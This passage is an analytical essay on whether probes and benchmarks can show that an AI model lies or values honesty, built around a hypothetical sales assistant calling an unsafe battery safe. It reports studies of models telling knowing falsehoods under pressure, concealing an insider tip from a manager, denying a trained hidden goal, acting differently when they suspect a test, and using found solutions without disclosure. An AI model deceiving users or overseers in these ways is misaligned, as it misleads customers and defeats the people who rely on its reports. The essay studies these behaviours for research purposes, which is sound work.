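Suppose the engineer rules out these explanations. The probe works on negated statements, on products it wasn't trained on, and on true and false answers given under the same sales instructions, and it still classifies "This battery is safe" as false. The engineer can then conclude that the assistant's activations contain information about the danger at the point where the probe reads them.

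That information might be little more than a copy of something in the prompt. In Jayabahu's main game, the system prompt stated the bit, and a probe could read it perfectly by layer 4. In another version, the model had to work the bit out, for example by comparing the lengths of two queues under a rule that varied. The probe then did no better than chance through layer 16 and became perfect only in later layers, which suggests that the model had to compute the answer first. If the battery's product sheet says "fire risk" and the engineer's probe detects it in the early layers, the probe may be detecting a copy of those words. If the sheet gives only the temperatures at which the cells failed, and the probe starts to work in the later layers, the assistant has probably inferred the risk.

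Even a perfect reading doesn't establish that the model uses the information. When Jayabahu pushed the Gemma model's activations along the direction that clearly revealed the bit, at most 2 answers in 1,000 became truthful, whereas Marks and Tegmark had changed their models' verdicts with similar interventions. So the engineer can say that the information is present and that the model may use it. To find out whether the assistant does use it, the engineer could ask for an evacuation plan for a building that already has the battery, and see whether the danger changes the plan.

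## From a hidden truth to a claim about values

Let p be the claim that the battery is unsafe. Suppose the engineer asks for the evacuation plan, and the assistant builds it around the risk of fire. The assistant has the information that p and uses it, but tells a customer that the battery is safe. We need five premises to conclude from this that the assistant cares more about sales than about honesty.

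1. The assistant asserts not-p.
2. An internal state represents p as true.
3. That state is the assistant's belief that p.
4. Asserting the opposite of what one believes is lying.
5. A liar doesn't value honesty, or values something else more.

The probe supports the second premise, and the probe and the evacuation plan together partly support the third. The other three premises need different evidence.

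### Asserting and reciting

To assert something is to vouch for it. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, study this through a puzzle that the philosopher G. E. Moore noticed. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could easily be true, since it often rains without our knowing. But nobody can sensibly assert it, because the first half presents the speaker as believing that it is raining and the second half denies it. The oddness disappears if a pupil reads "The side gate is closed" aloud from a worksheet and adds that she doesn't believe it, because reading a sentence aloud doesn't commit her to it.

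Zheng and colleagues asked 12 models whether sentences like these made sense. The models accepted the odd sentences more often when the speaker was reading them aloud than when the speaker was asserting them. The increase was 53 percentage points when the models reasoned first and 40 when they didn't, compared with 6 and 15 for ordinary sentences. So models can generally distinguish asserting from reciting when they judge someone else's speech. Philosophers still disagree about the separate question of whether models themselves assert anything.

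A superficialist would ask whether the assistant vouches for "This battery is safe", meaning that it stands by the claim later in the conversation and corrects it if new test results contradict it. If it would just as readily write "The company describes this battery as safe, though I don't believe it", it is closer to the pupil with the worksheet.

Chance also affects what a model writes. A model scores every possible next word, and the software that runs it often picks at random among the higher-scoring ones. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, put a factual record in the prompt and measured which answer a model favored before the software picked one. The software sometimes picked a false answer even when the model favored the true one. Its settings allowed this in only 123 of 480 cases for Gemma 4 26B and 31 of 480 for Qwen 3.6 27B, and about one answer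 in five was false in those cases. The engineer should therefore generate the reply to the customer many times before concluding that the assistant tends to say it.

### Finding the belief without a probe

Let us grant the second premise and suppose the probe is reliable. A strict superficialist still has to reject the third premise, since no single internal state can be a pattern of dispositions. The argument still works if we replace that premise with the claim that the assistant has the belief* that the battery is unsafe, and treat the internal state as evidence of that belief*. Researchers can then also look for the belief* in the assistant's behavior.

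*The MASK Benchmark* does this on a large scale, with 1,500 examples. Each concerns a checkable claim, such as that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. One prompt pressures the model to misstate the fact, for instance by giving it a job that the truth would make harder. The researchers also asked a neutral question about the same fact three times and, for yes-or-no claims, added two related questions. They credited the model with a belief only if all the answers agreed. A second model identified the answer each reply gave, and a program compared them. A statement made under pressure counted as a lie if it contradicted the belief. Evasive replies and replies from a model with no settled belief did not count as lies. On a sample of 150 examples, this automated procedure agreed with human labels 86.4% of the time.

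In the paper's main results, models lied on between 26.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63.0% (Grok 2) of examples, and none openly told the truth on more than 46%. Models trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60), so a model with more accurate beliefs isn't necessarily more honest.

Many later models do much better. On Scale Labs' *MASK*, a leaderboard that uses 500 unpublished examples, the best honesty scores are about 96%. These scores count evasions and missing beliefs as honest, and those make up between 25% and 35% of replies, so a model that scores 96% openly tells the truth much less often. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of Anthropic's results on the public examples, gives 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview and 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. Progress hasn't been steady. In *Replicating the MASK benchmark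 on the latest frontier models*, most of the seven newer models tested still fit the old trend, but two were far more honest than their training compute would predict.

More than a quarter of the leaderboard's examples closely resemble the battery case. In these examples, the system prompt privately gives the model some facts and encourages it to tell the user a false story. The researchers assume that the model believes those facts, without asking it what it believes.

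*Telling FIBS*, from October 2026, turns this assumption into an explicit criterion. It defines a knowing falsehood as a reply that asserts at least one statement the model believes to be false, even if the statement happens to be true. Besides the criterion about training, it has two ways to establish the belief:

- *Contextual evidence*: the conversation so far contains clear evidence for the belief, such as the output of a tool.
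- *Neutral elicitation*: the model would very probably state the belief if the researchers removed the pressure to deny it and changed as little else as possible.

If the product sheet in the assistant's instructions lists battery fires, the first criterion is enough to show that "This battery is safe" was a knowing falsehood, and the engineer doesn't need a probe. Probes are more useful when the transcript doesn't show whether the model is lying. In one experiment, two models denied having the same hidden goal. Only one of them had it, so the same denial was a lie from that model and honest from the other. A probe distinguished the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 0.995.

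Probes can also help with a weakness of neutral elicitation, which assumes that a model still believes under pressure what it says without pressure. Pressure could change the belief itself. The MASK benchmark excludes prompts that claim new evidence, to try to prevent this. A probe can check more directly by reading the model's state when it makes the false statement.

Another experiment in *Telling FIBS* makes it doubtful that the assistant has one set of beliefs, as the phrase "the assistant's belief" implies. The researchers trained a model to steer business customers toward a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. With free users it behaved like the original model. The probe flagged 94% of the model's denials as false when the system prompt described the user as a business customer, but only 2%, the same as its false-alarm rate, when the prompt described the user as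 being on the free tier. *Telling FIBS* suggests that the free-tier persona might "believe" it has no goal of promoting Bird Labs. A superficialist can say that the model has different dispositions in the two settings, and that the question "What does it believe about its goals?" has no single answer.

### Deferred commitment

Shkolnikov argued in September 2026 that when someone asks a model afterwards what it was thinking, its answer may describe a commitment that didn't exist before the question.

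In the experiment's guessing game, the prompt gave the model ten numbered options and told it to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". A language model's state at any point depends only on its weights and the text so far, so every run that had reached "DONE" was in the same state. Yet when Shkolnikov asked which option the model had chosen, the answers were spread across all ten. The different answers therefore couldn't have come from different secret choices. Shkolnikov calls it an error of *deferred commitment* to treat such a report as evidence of an earlier choice.

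When the prompt stated that the secret choice was number 8, the models gave that option about 99.9% of the probability, so they could stick to a secret choice once there was one. Their explanations were less trustworthy, because after a choice had appeared in the text, the models gave reasons that fitted it but couldn't have produced it.

This casts more doubt on the assistant's confessions than on its factual answers. If the engineer asks whether the battery is dangerous, the assistant can draw on a product sheet that was in the prompt throughout. If the engineer asks, "Were you trying to mislead that customer?", there may have been no earlier intention for the assistant to report. The same goes for "Do you care more about sales than about safety?"

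Shkolnikov's argument is about models' answers, and Shkolnikov explicitly allows that models may have belief-like representations, which probing and steering could distinguish from later reports. But some probes also depend on a later question. The probes in *Telling FIBS* usually add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" to the conversation, fill in "Yes" and "No" as replies, and compare the scores. These scores therefore depend on a state that the question helped to create.

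The engineer's probe avoids this difficulty because it reads the activation at the end of "This battery is safe" and adds nothing to it. But a reading taken at that point shows only that the model represents the finished sentence as false. It doesn't show whether the model represented the danger while generating the sentence. People sometimes realize that something is wrong only after hearing themselves say it. To rule out a similar delay in the model, the engineer could check whether a probe can detect the danger in the activations for the customer's question, before the reply begins.

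Deferred commitment is a bigger problem for the view that beliefs are stored states than for superficialism. A man asked whether his dentist has ever climbed Everest may say no at once, though he has never considered the question. He was already disposed to say no, and to be astonished if he turned out to be wrong. Likewise, if the assistant calls the battery dangerous every time someone asks neutrally, a superficialist can say it was disposed to do so before anyone asked. The guessing game is different because the models were disposed to name one of the ten options, but not any particular one.

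### The intention to deceive

Premise 4 is false on the traditional definition of lying, which also requires the speaker to intend the listener to believe the statement. *The MASK Benchmark* adopts this definition but builds the intention into its scenarios and doesn't check for it separately. Its prompts involve things like press statements and grant proposals, where a false answer could plausibly mislead someone, and it excludes prompts such as "Say that the Moon is made of cheese". This design is sensible, but it establishes only that the setting was suitable for deceiving someone. *Telling FIBS* sets intention aside, so it refers to knowing falsehoods rather than lies.

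Shkolnikov tested for something closer to intention. In a simulation based on earlier research, the model plays Alpha, an automated trading system that has traded on an insider tip and must report to a manager called Amy. If the model denies having had the tip because it wants to mislead Amy, it should have much less reason to deny it once she knows the truth. So Shkolnikov told the model either that Amy already knew or that she knew only what the report said, without giving it more to gain in either case. When Amy didn't know, the preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen.

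A superficialist could count this sensitivity to what the listener knows as part of the pattern for intending to deceive. But the sensitivity isn't very stable, since the differences were 59 and 25 points with positively phrased questions and only 8 and 1 with negatively phrased ones. A person who meant to fool Amy would presumably still try to when the question was phrased negatively.

The engineer could run the same test by telling the assistant that the customer has already read the report on battery fires. If the assistant still says the battery is safe, it is probably not trying to make the customer believe it, and may be saying what it thinks its job requires.

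### Five speakers

Suppose five people say "This battery is safe", all of them believe it isn't, and a probe would give the same reading for each. The first is a liar who works on commission. The second is an actor playing a salesman. The third is flattering a customer who is proud of choosing the battery. The fourth is an employee reading a script. The fifth is comforting an anxious owner who can't have the battery removed until morning. The table shows what each values and how they would typically behave in other situations.

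| Speaker | What the speaker values | If someone plans to put the battery in a nursery | If a friend sincerely asks for the truth | If honesty is costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar | The commission, above safety and honesty | Repeats that it is safe | May admit the danger, since the friend isn't buying | Lies |
| Actor | The line gives no indication | Steps out of the role to warn them, if the plan is real | Explains that it was a line in a play | Depends on values that the role doesn't reveal |
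| Flatterer | Being liked | Says whatever the person hopes to hear | Says whatever the friend hopes to hear | Avoids any truth that would displease |
| Employee | Obedience or keeping the job, and perhaps honesty too | Abandons the script, if safety matters more than obedience | Tells the truth after work | Keeps to the script, unless honesty matters more than the job |
| Comforter | The owner's peace of mind | Tells the truth, because a warning can now prevent harm | Tells the truth | Tells the truth if only the speaker pays for it |

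Only the liar fits the conclusion the engineer was tempted to draw. The actor isn't lying, and the comforter may care a great deal about honesty. No single test separates all five. A friend who asks for the truth could get it from any of them except the flatterer, so a private confession shows very little about whether the speaker would sell a dangerous battery to a stranger.

The table also shows what is wrong with premise 5. Its second half is close to a truism, because if someone lies, something evidently outweighed honesty on that occasion. But the premise doesn't identify what that was, and something can outweigh honesty once without mattering more to the speaker. Someone may lie in a panic, feel sick about it, and correct it the next day. On a superficialist view, that person can value honesty more than whatever the lie protected, because the lie was an exception to an otherwise consistent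 pattern.

For a language model, the employee is often the most natural comparison. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a lower MASK score than for other Claude models released since Mythos Preview. Anthropic traced the decline to system prompts that steered the model toward claims it didn't believe, such as that the moon landing was faked. In its written reasoning, the model recognized that the claim was false, but it made the claim anyway, partly because it judged the reply to be "low-harm". This looks like the behavior of an employee who will read a silly script aloud but might refuse to read a dangerous one. A test with dangerous scripts would show whether the comparison holds.

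The same model did somewhat better than its predecessors in Anthropic's broader audit, which involved about 4,100 simulated investigations. Although it had become more willing to write falsehoods on request, it was less sycophantic and less likely to claim falsely that it had finished a task. A superficialist would probably call this an in-between case.

The engineer can also find out how much of the battery assistant's behavior comes from a script. In another version of the trading simulation, Shkolnikov gave the model either a goal and a reason to hide the tip, or the same goal and reason plus a script, which was to credit the trade to public analysis. Adding the script raised the preference for concealment by about 48 percentage points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. If the battery assistant calls the battery safe only when its instructions supply that answer, it resembles the employee. If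 a sales target is enough to make it say so, it has produced the deception without a script, and the comparison with the liar becomes more plausible.

Shkolnikov draws the stronger conclusion that deceptive behavior doesn't show a model has a goal of its own, because the goal could always have come from the prompt or the training data. Superficialists would dispute this, since they generally don't think that where a value came from is part of what makes it a value. An employee might absorb her company's aims so thoroughly that she tries to sell batteries to her neighbors on weekends. She would then value sales, even though she got the idea from her employer. The relevant question about the assistant is how much of the pattern remains when the prompt changes.

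### Why a belief isn't yet a value

The internal state in premise 2 resembles a belief because it ought to change with the evidence. If the engineer gives the assistant a convincing report that the company has fixed the fault, the assistant should stop representing the battery as unsafe. Any concern it has for customers' safety should stay the same, but that concern would no longer be a reason against recommending the battery. The same value can therefore accompany opposite beliefs about whether the battery is safe.

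Two assistants could agree on every fact, including how likely a fire is, how much the company earns from a sale and how upset the customer would be, yet only one might warn the customer. To explain the difference, we need to know how each ranks safety against sales when it can't have both. A truth probe could identify every factual belief correctly and still not reveal this ranking.

*The MASK Benchmark* tries to measure the ranking directly. The researchers asked models to choose between described outcomes and used the choices to estimate how much each model preferred one to another. The outcomes included ten honest acts, such as returning a lost wallet, and ten dishonest ones, such as hiding a product defect from a client to close a deal. Models with a stronger preference for the honest acts lied less on the benchmark, with a correlation of about −0.5 even when the researchers included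 examples where a model had no consistent belief. This suggests that choosing honest outcomes and telling the truth under pressure are part of the same pattern. But the correlation across models is only moderate, so a particular model could easily choose the honest outcomes and still lie under pressure.

Michael Smith's theory complicates the contrast between belief and value, because it holds that valuing something is believing that there is a normative reason in its favor. If that is right, values are beliefs, and the engineer could in principle use a truth probe to find them. The engineer would give the assistant a sentence like "I have good reason to warn customers about fires, even if it costs a sale" and check whether the probe classified it as true. But a positive result might show only that the assistant knows what most people would say, as a student can know the expected answer on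 an ethics exam without believing it.

Smith's theory also makes premise 5 less plausible. People often fail to do what they believe they have good reason to do. On his view, a weak-willed salesman who is convinced that he ought to warn his customers still values warning them, even as he lies to them. A superficialist can accept that valuing is a kind of belief but will then ask whether the salesman has the rest of the pattern for that belief, such as guilt, or relief when a customer decides not to buy.

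### When the probe and the assertion agree

Now suppose the assistant tells the customer that the battery can catch fire, and the probe classifies that sentence as true. The assistant says what it believes, but this isn't enough to show that it values honesty. A witness may tell the truth because a camera recorded the event. To learn whether she values honesty, we need to know what she would have said without the camera.

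Developers train models to be honest, with some success. According to xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), such training reduced how often the model lied. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes one method, in which another model judges how serious bad behavior is and training reduces the reward accordingly. This could produce a model that is always honest, or one that is honest only when it expects a judge to notice dishonesty.

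The training alone doesn't show that the honesty is fake. Children learn not to lie partly because their parents punish them for it, and many grow up to value honesty. As with the employee, a superficialist cares how far the pattern extends. If the model behaves differently when it suspects a test, that is hard to find out. Anthropic's internal readings linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, but cheema pointed out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) that the company gave little indication of how this changed the model's behavior.

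A model can also be dishonest without saying anything false. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5.1 programming tasks in which the solution was already in the files, for example in a newer version of the same software. In 70.1% of cases, the model used such an answer without telling the user where it came from. Its final message could still be entirely true, in which case a truth probe would have no false statement to flag.

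The absence of conflict also does not show that a model's values are good, because a model convinced that its harmful conduct is right may not show the conflict that deception probes are meant to detect.

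## Internal representations of preference and value

A truth probe can't reveal how a model ranks its options, so several groups have looked for internal states that reveal this. Their results bear directly on the layer account, which requires a state that represents something as valuable.

### From choices to a preference vector

Gilg and colleagues started from behavior. They showed a model two tasks at a time, such as a competition math problem and a request for a short story, and had it choose one and complete it. Their 6,000 tasks came from real conversations, sets of everyday instructions, math competitions, and collections of harmful or ethically awkward requests. From the choices they calculated a utility for each task, a number that is higher the more readily the model chooses it. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier report from the same project,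 gives the formula:

P(A over B) = Φ(u(A) − u(B))

Here u is a task's utility and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the two utilities are equal, the model chooses A half the time. If A's utility is higher by 1, the model chooses A about 84% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, about 98%. At this stage the utilities only summarize the model's choices, so even a behaviorist could accept them.

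The researchers then trained a linear probe to predict a task's utility from the model's activation at the end of a prompt containing only that task. They call the probe's weights the preference vector. For Google's Gemma-3-27B, the correlation between predicted and actual utilities was 0.867 on new tasks and 0.834 on new tasks from topics left out of training. For Alibaba's larger Qwen-3.5-122B, the correlations were 0.943 and 0.872.

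Accurate prediction doesn't show that the probe detects an evaluation. Gemma tends to choose math problems and avoid harmful requests, so a probe that only recognized math problems would predict its choices fairly well. To check for this, Gilg and colleagues trained a second probe on the output of a text encoder, a separate model that represents what a text is about and plays no part in Gemma's choices. The second probe predicted those choices less accurately, especially on new topics.

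In a more awkward result from the earlier report, activations from Gemma's base model, the version before any assistant training, also predicted the assistant's preferences, with a correlation of 0.63. A base model presumably has no stable preferences among tasks. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* suggests that it may instead represent complex facts that correlate with being preferred, much as an animal could represent that an action leads to food without that representation being a desire for food.

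### Does the reading follow the preference?

One can separate evaluation from description by changing what the model prefers while keeping the task the same. Gilg and colleagues did this with instructions like "You adore cheese" and "You hate cheese". On tasks about the subject of the instruction, changes in the probe's score correlated with changes in the model's choices at about 0.95. The correlation was still 0.88 when they set two preferences against each other, for instance by offering a math problem about cheese to a model told that it loved cheese but found math tedious. They also changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography to make the character either fascinated or bored by a topic. Out of 50 tasks, the one on that topic showed the largest rise in score between the two versions in 36 of 40 comparisons for Gemma and 26 of 28 for Qwen.

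A probe that detected only topics would fail these tests. One that detected whatever the prompt made prominent might pass some of them, but prominence would not easily explain why "You hate cheese" lowers the score, since that prompt also makes cheese prominent.

The preference vector also separates true statements from false ones, by 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.27 in Qwen, presumably because a helpful assistant favors saying true things. When the researchers told Gemma to play a compulsive liar, the separation reversed to −1.84. Ordinary role-play hardly changed the readings of the truth probes that Sturgeon and colleagues used. The comparison is loose because the two groups worked mainly with different models, but the contrast is what one would expect if a truth probe tracks what the model represents as true and a preference probe tracks what the current character favors. An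 engineer who used a preference probe as a lie detector on a model playing a salesperson could therefore get a high score for "This battery is safe" simply because a salesperson would favor saying it.

The most extreme character in the study is Damien Kross, whose prompt says that he enjoys other people's suffering and that constructive tasks disgust him. The researchers wrote replies to 500 harmful requests and to harmless requests on the same topics, presented them as the model's own, and read the probe at the end of each. In Gemma, the harmful replies scored 4.52 lower than the harmless ones under the ordinary assistant prompt, but 1.15 higher under the Kross prompt. The text encoder's probe, applied to the same conversations, still scored the harmful replies lower. In Qwen, the Kross prompt narrowed the gap but did not reverse it.

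### Changing the choice

To test whether the vector affects choices, Gilg and colleagues added it to Gemma's activations over the words of one task and subtracted it over the words of the other. As they raised the steering strength from −6% to +6% of the activations' usual size, the chance that the model chose the first task rose from about 1% to about 99%. A random vector of the same size had no effect. They chose the 6% limit after seeing results, so the exact endpoints are exploratory, but an effect this large doesn't depend on them. The earlier report, which used a probe from layer 31, had moved choices by only about 17% on borderline pairs. Steering worked mainly between layers 17 and 26, which probably explains much of the improvement.

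The same method failed on Qwen. In a small pilot with ten pairs of tasks, it changed the probability of choosing a task by at most 0.06, compared with 0.94 in Gemma at a comparable strength. Increasing the strength up to 40-fold didn't help. Yet Qwen's probe predicted utilities slightly better than Gemma's did.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) gives one reason why a good probe can be a poor steering vector. It compares steering along a probe's direction with steering along the difference between two average activations, with a fixed limit on side effects. To a first approximation, the probe's relative effect is

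(how much harder one can push along it) × (the cosine between the two directions),

where a cosine of 1 means that the directions are the same and 0 that they are perpendicular. In the cases it covers, one could push 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard along the probe's direction, but the cosine was only 0.25 to 0.46. The probe should therefore have had somewhere between a third and two thirds of the other direction's effect. A gap of that size wouldn't account for a fifteenfold difference between Gemma and Qwen, unless Qwen's preference probe was much further off. Gilg and colleagues point to Qwen's architecture, which sends each piece of text through only some of the model's parts and is known to respond weakly to this kind of steering.

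Another surprising result was that Gemma made the same choice as before on 98% to 99% of pairs when the researchers removed the preference vector's component from its activations. Removing a random direction changed its choices more. The researchers suggest that Gemma's choices depend on many directions at once, so removing this one has little effect.

### One vector, several characters

Gilg and colleagues also tested whether each persona has its own way of representing preferences. They applied the probe trained on the ordinary assistant to activations from six other characters, including a mathematician, a slacker, a contrarian and Kross. If the probe could detect only the assistant's preferences, it should predict another character's preferences no better than the assistant's own preferences do. It did better for all six. Kross's utilities were mildly opposed to the assistant's (a correlation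 of −0.146), but the probe's predictions had a correlation of +0.243 with his utilities.

The correlation of 0.243 is a modest success, since it accounts for about 6% of the variation in what Kross prefers. It may also be fragile, because in *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, a sadist with the same name and a very similar prompt produced a correlation of −0.16. The steering results are better evidence that the characters share something. Steering Gemma along the assistant's vector moved the six characters' choices from about 5% to about 95% on average, and it could make Kross choose the helpful task.

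This last result also counts against the idea that the vector tracks obedience to the prompt, a problem that undermined many truth probes. If it did, adding it should have pushed Kross toward the harmful task wherever the researchers applied it. When they steered Gemma on open-ended questions instead of choices, the effect depended on the character. Kross's answers became more evil, rising from 3.1 to 4.9 on the researchers' scale, while the assistant's stayed at the bottom. Steering the assistant in one direction instead made it invent safety concerns about harmless requests, and steering it in the other made it turn down work as beneath it.

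Other representations seem to depend more on who is speaking. Researchers usually extract a trait vector, such as one for assertiveness, from the default assistant. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that when the model plays a character instead, the vector differs materially from one persona to another. These differences are consistent across traits, and they go along with differences in how well the vectors steer and how well the probes work. An honesty vector that the engineer took from the ordinary assistant might therefore work worse when the same model plays a salesperson, the role in which the engineer needs it.

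### The value axis

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) use "value" in a different sense, borrowed from reinforcement learning, to mean how likely the model's current course is to achieve its goal. To find a direction for this, they used a guessing game in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and receives only +1 or −1 after each attempt. They took the first paragraph the player wrote after discovering the rule and subtracted the average activation before the dash from the average activation after it, when the player has just done what earns a point.

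The resulting axis in Qwen3-8B had much wider uses. Readings along it were higher when the model expressed confidence in a math answer, and fell just before it wrote something like "Wait" and changed its approach. Pushing activations up the axis made the model express less self-doubt and explain its code less. Among real users' questions, some of the lowest readings came from "is Taiwan China?" and similar political questions, perhaps because the model expects to have trouble giving a good answer rather than because it dislikes Taiwan.

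Jiang and colleagues then trained preferences into models to test whether the axis detected them. They trained 50 versions of Qwen3-8B with direct preference optimization, a method that uses pairs of answers with one marked as better. Each version learned to pick a particular word, such as "accordion", from a short list. The table shows how often each version chose its word, and how often that word had the highest reading on the axis of any option.

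| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Model chooses the word (50 models) | 27% | 88% |
| Axis peaks on the word as the model's answer (50 models) | 21% | 36.2% |
| Axis peaks on the word as the model's answer (10 models) | 24.1% | 35.9% |
| Axis peaks on the word in the user's list (10 models) | 19.3% | 20.2% |

The training clearly affected the axis, but far less than it affected the choice. Subtracting 36.2 from 88 shows that in at least half of the trials, a trained model chose its word even though the axis peaked on a different one. Anyone using the axis to identify a model's preferred word would usually be wrong. The axis also hardly responded to the word in the user's list, where the model could consider it before choosing, and steering the word upward there didn't make the model choose it more often.

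Jiang and colleagues conclude that the axis reflects the model's confidence in its own course rather than how desirable the word is. A second direction, the "boundary" axis, looks more like desirability. They built it by comparing whole paragraphs from before and after the player's first success. After training, its value rose on the preferred word both in the user's list and in the answer, and steering along it raised the rate of choosing a word from 37.7% to 44.1%. The effect is real but small compared with Gilg and colleagues' results.

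The training had a side effect that no one would have predicted from the models' choices. When the researchers asked trained models to use the preferred word in variable names, the models wrote shorter code with fewer comments, as if they had become more confident. But a model that picks "accordion" from lists and comments its code a little less has hardly any of the pattern that makes up valuing something.

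### Priority margins

Che and Wu (2026), in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, studied conflicts between values like the one the battery assistant faces. Each request they wrote put two values in conflict, from a set of ten that included honesty, helpfulness, privacy and autonomy. In one, a user wants a glowing review of a cousin's cafe that the user hasn't visited. A second model scored each response from 0 to 100 on how well it preserved each of the two values, and the difference between the scores showed which value the response favored.

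Che and Wu tried to predict this difference from activations. In the simplest version of their method, each value i has a fixed number, its loading λᵢ, and each activation is reduced to a single number, z. The priority margin between values i and j is

mᵢⱼ = (λᵢ − λⱼ) z,

and a positive margin predicts that value i will win. Suppose the loadings are 0.5 for privacy, 0.1 for honesty and −0.6 for helpfulness. The margin between privacy and honesty is then 0.4z, and the margin between honesty and helpfulness is 0.7z. Adding them gives 1.1z for privacy against helpfulness, so one can predict that conflict without having any examples of it. In five models, predictions for pairs that the researchers had left out reached an average AUROC of 0.69 to 0.81. They were weaker when both values were protective ones, like fairness and privacy, and in some cases a value with few connections to the others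 ended up on the wrong side.

With labeled examples of a given conflict, the method could predict which value would lose from readings taken at the end of the prompt, before the model wrote anything. Its AUROC was 0.79 to 0.88 on three conflicts, including one between honesty and helpfulness, while a classifier that saw only the text scored about 0.7. Steering also worked on Qwen2.5-7B, the only model it was tried on. Switching the push from one value to the other moved the judged difference by 42.8 points on average, compared with 3.2 for random directions.

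The loadings don't rank the model's values, because which value outweighs the other also depends on the request. If a request makes z equal 2, privacy outweighs helpfulness by 2.2. If another makes z equal −1, helpfulness outweighs privacy by 1.1, although the loadings are the same. Che and Wu state that what they measure is "not a fixed priority assigned to a value". Finding out whether a model generally puts privacy first would require looking at the margins over many requests, which a superficialist would describe as looking at a disposition.

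### Two readings of the preference vector

The layer theorist could gain the most from Gilg and colleagues' results. In Gemma, they found a state that tracks how good an option is for the model and changes when the model's preferences change. Altering the state also alters the model's choice. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* describes such a state as encoding "how much do i want this?", and notes that many philosophers take desires to be evaluative representations that drive behavior. If valuing is a kind of desiring, as Harman holds, such a state is at least a plausible part of valuing.

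A superficialist can reply that the same vector gives high scores to helpfulness when Gemma is the assistant and to cruelty when Gemma is Kross, so the vector itself can't be either character's valuing. To know what a character values, we need to know which tasks raise the score and in what circumstances, which is a dispositional fact.

This reply is too quick as it stands, because representationalists don't think that a representation of goodness is a value on its own. A miser and a saint can both write "I love this" in their diaries and mean different things by "this". Likewise, an activation that scores high on the preference vector also represents a task. When Gemma plays Kross, it represents a cruel task as good, which is a different state from representing a kind one as good. The layer theorist can therefore tell the two characters apart at any given moment by the contents of their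 states, without mentioning dispositions.

Valuing lasts longer than a moment. A man who values kindness still values it while he fills in a tax return, even if nothing in his mind then represents kindness as good. Gemma's preference for helping people is also supposed to exist between tasks, when the model has no activations. So a passing activation is at most an episode of wanting or approving. The value must be whatever lasts from one episode to the next, and superficialism already offers a candidate, the tendency to have such episodes and act on them.

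### Standing values in the weights

The layer theorist can answer that the lasting state is in the model's weights. In *Do bots feel bad?*, a review of the evidence for pleasure-like and pain-like states in language models, Williams (2026) distinguishes occurrent states from standing states. Occurrent states, such as the pain of a stubbed toe, rise and fade, while standing states, such as the belief that stubbing a toe hurts, persist while one is thinking about something else. In a language model, activations are occurrent, and standing states might be stored in the weights.

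In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2025) compared two ways a model comes to express a value, using ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as benevolence, power and tradition. In one condition there was no system prompt, so any value in the reply came from training. In the other, the researchers prompted the model to hold a particular value. For each condition, they subtracted the average activation for replies that didn't express the value from the average for replies that did. The two resulting vectors partly overlapped, and both changed how models answered a standard values questionnaire, including in languages the researchers hadn't used to find the vectors. The part unique to training made replies more varied, while the part unique to prompting made the model more obedient in general, even on tasks unrelated to the value.

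They then traced the vectors to individual neurons. A neuron has fixed input weights, a, and fixed output weights, b. If x is the activation that reaches it, the neuron adds

f(x · a) b

to the model's running state, where f is a fixed function that, roughly speaking, lets positive numbers through and blocks negative ones. If x · a is 3, the neuron adds 3b. If it is −2, the neuron adds almost nothing. Han and colleagues looked for neurons whose output weights line up with a value vector. Some contributed to the part that the two conditions share, and others to the part unique to training or to prompting. Since a and b stay the same from one conversation to the next, the layer theorist can point to them as something that lasts.

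The layer account requires these weights to *represent* benevolence as valuable, but it isn't clear that they do. A neuron that adds the benevolence vector when a certain pattern reaches it helps to produce benevolent replies, and perhaps representations of kindness as good. Described this way, the neuron is part of what gives the model a disposition, and a superficialist can accept that.

Gemma has the same weights whether it plays the assistant or Kross. If its standing values are in its weights, the weights must somehow contain the values of the assistant, Kross and every other character it could play. A natural way to single out the model's own values is to pick the ones that operate by default, when nobody has asked for a character. That seems right, and it is how we would treat a person who behaves cruelly only under hypnosis. However, the layer theorist is then using the model's dispositions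 to decide which parts of the weights count as its values, because "by default" specifies a condition.

One way out is that the values belong to the persona, not the model. Williams discusses a proposal of this kind by Pierre Beckmann and Patrick Butlin, two of Gilg's coauthors. On their view, the weights and the prompt together create a character, and Kross really does value cruelty for as long as he exists. The preference vector would then be machinery that personas share, just as a miser and a saint both have a reward system in their brains. This fits the steering results well. It also means that the engineer should ask what the sales assistant values, which may differ from what the underlying model values.

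Training a character into the weights should be a good test of the layer theorist's answer, but the results are mixed. When Gilg and colleagues trained a sadist into Qwen-3.5-122B, the ordinary assistant's probe failed on the sadist (correlation −0.10), and the sadist's probe failed on the assistant (+0.05). Each probe worked well on its own character. But the assistant's probe beat the baseline on each of eleven characters that other researchers had trained into Llama-3.1-8B. Perhaps characters are more separate in larger models, or perhaps sadism requires a bigger change than sarcasm does.

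Although the probe failed to transfer, the sadist clearly preferred the harmful task, which it chose 78% of the time. The researchers judged from these choices that the training had worked, but they needed a new probe to read the same preferences from the activations. A layer theorist could say that the new training created a new state with the same kind of content. A superficialist would add that the state has the same kind of content mostly because of what it leads the model to choose.

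### Desire, belief, confidence or role-play?

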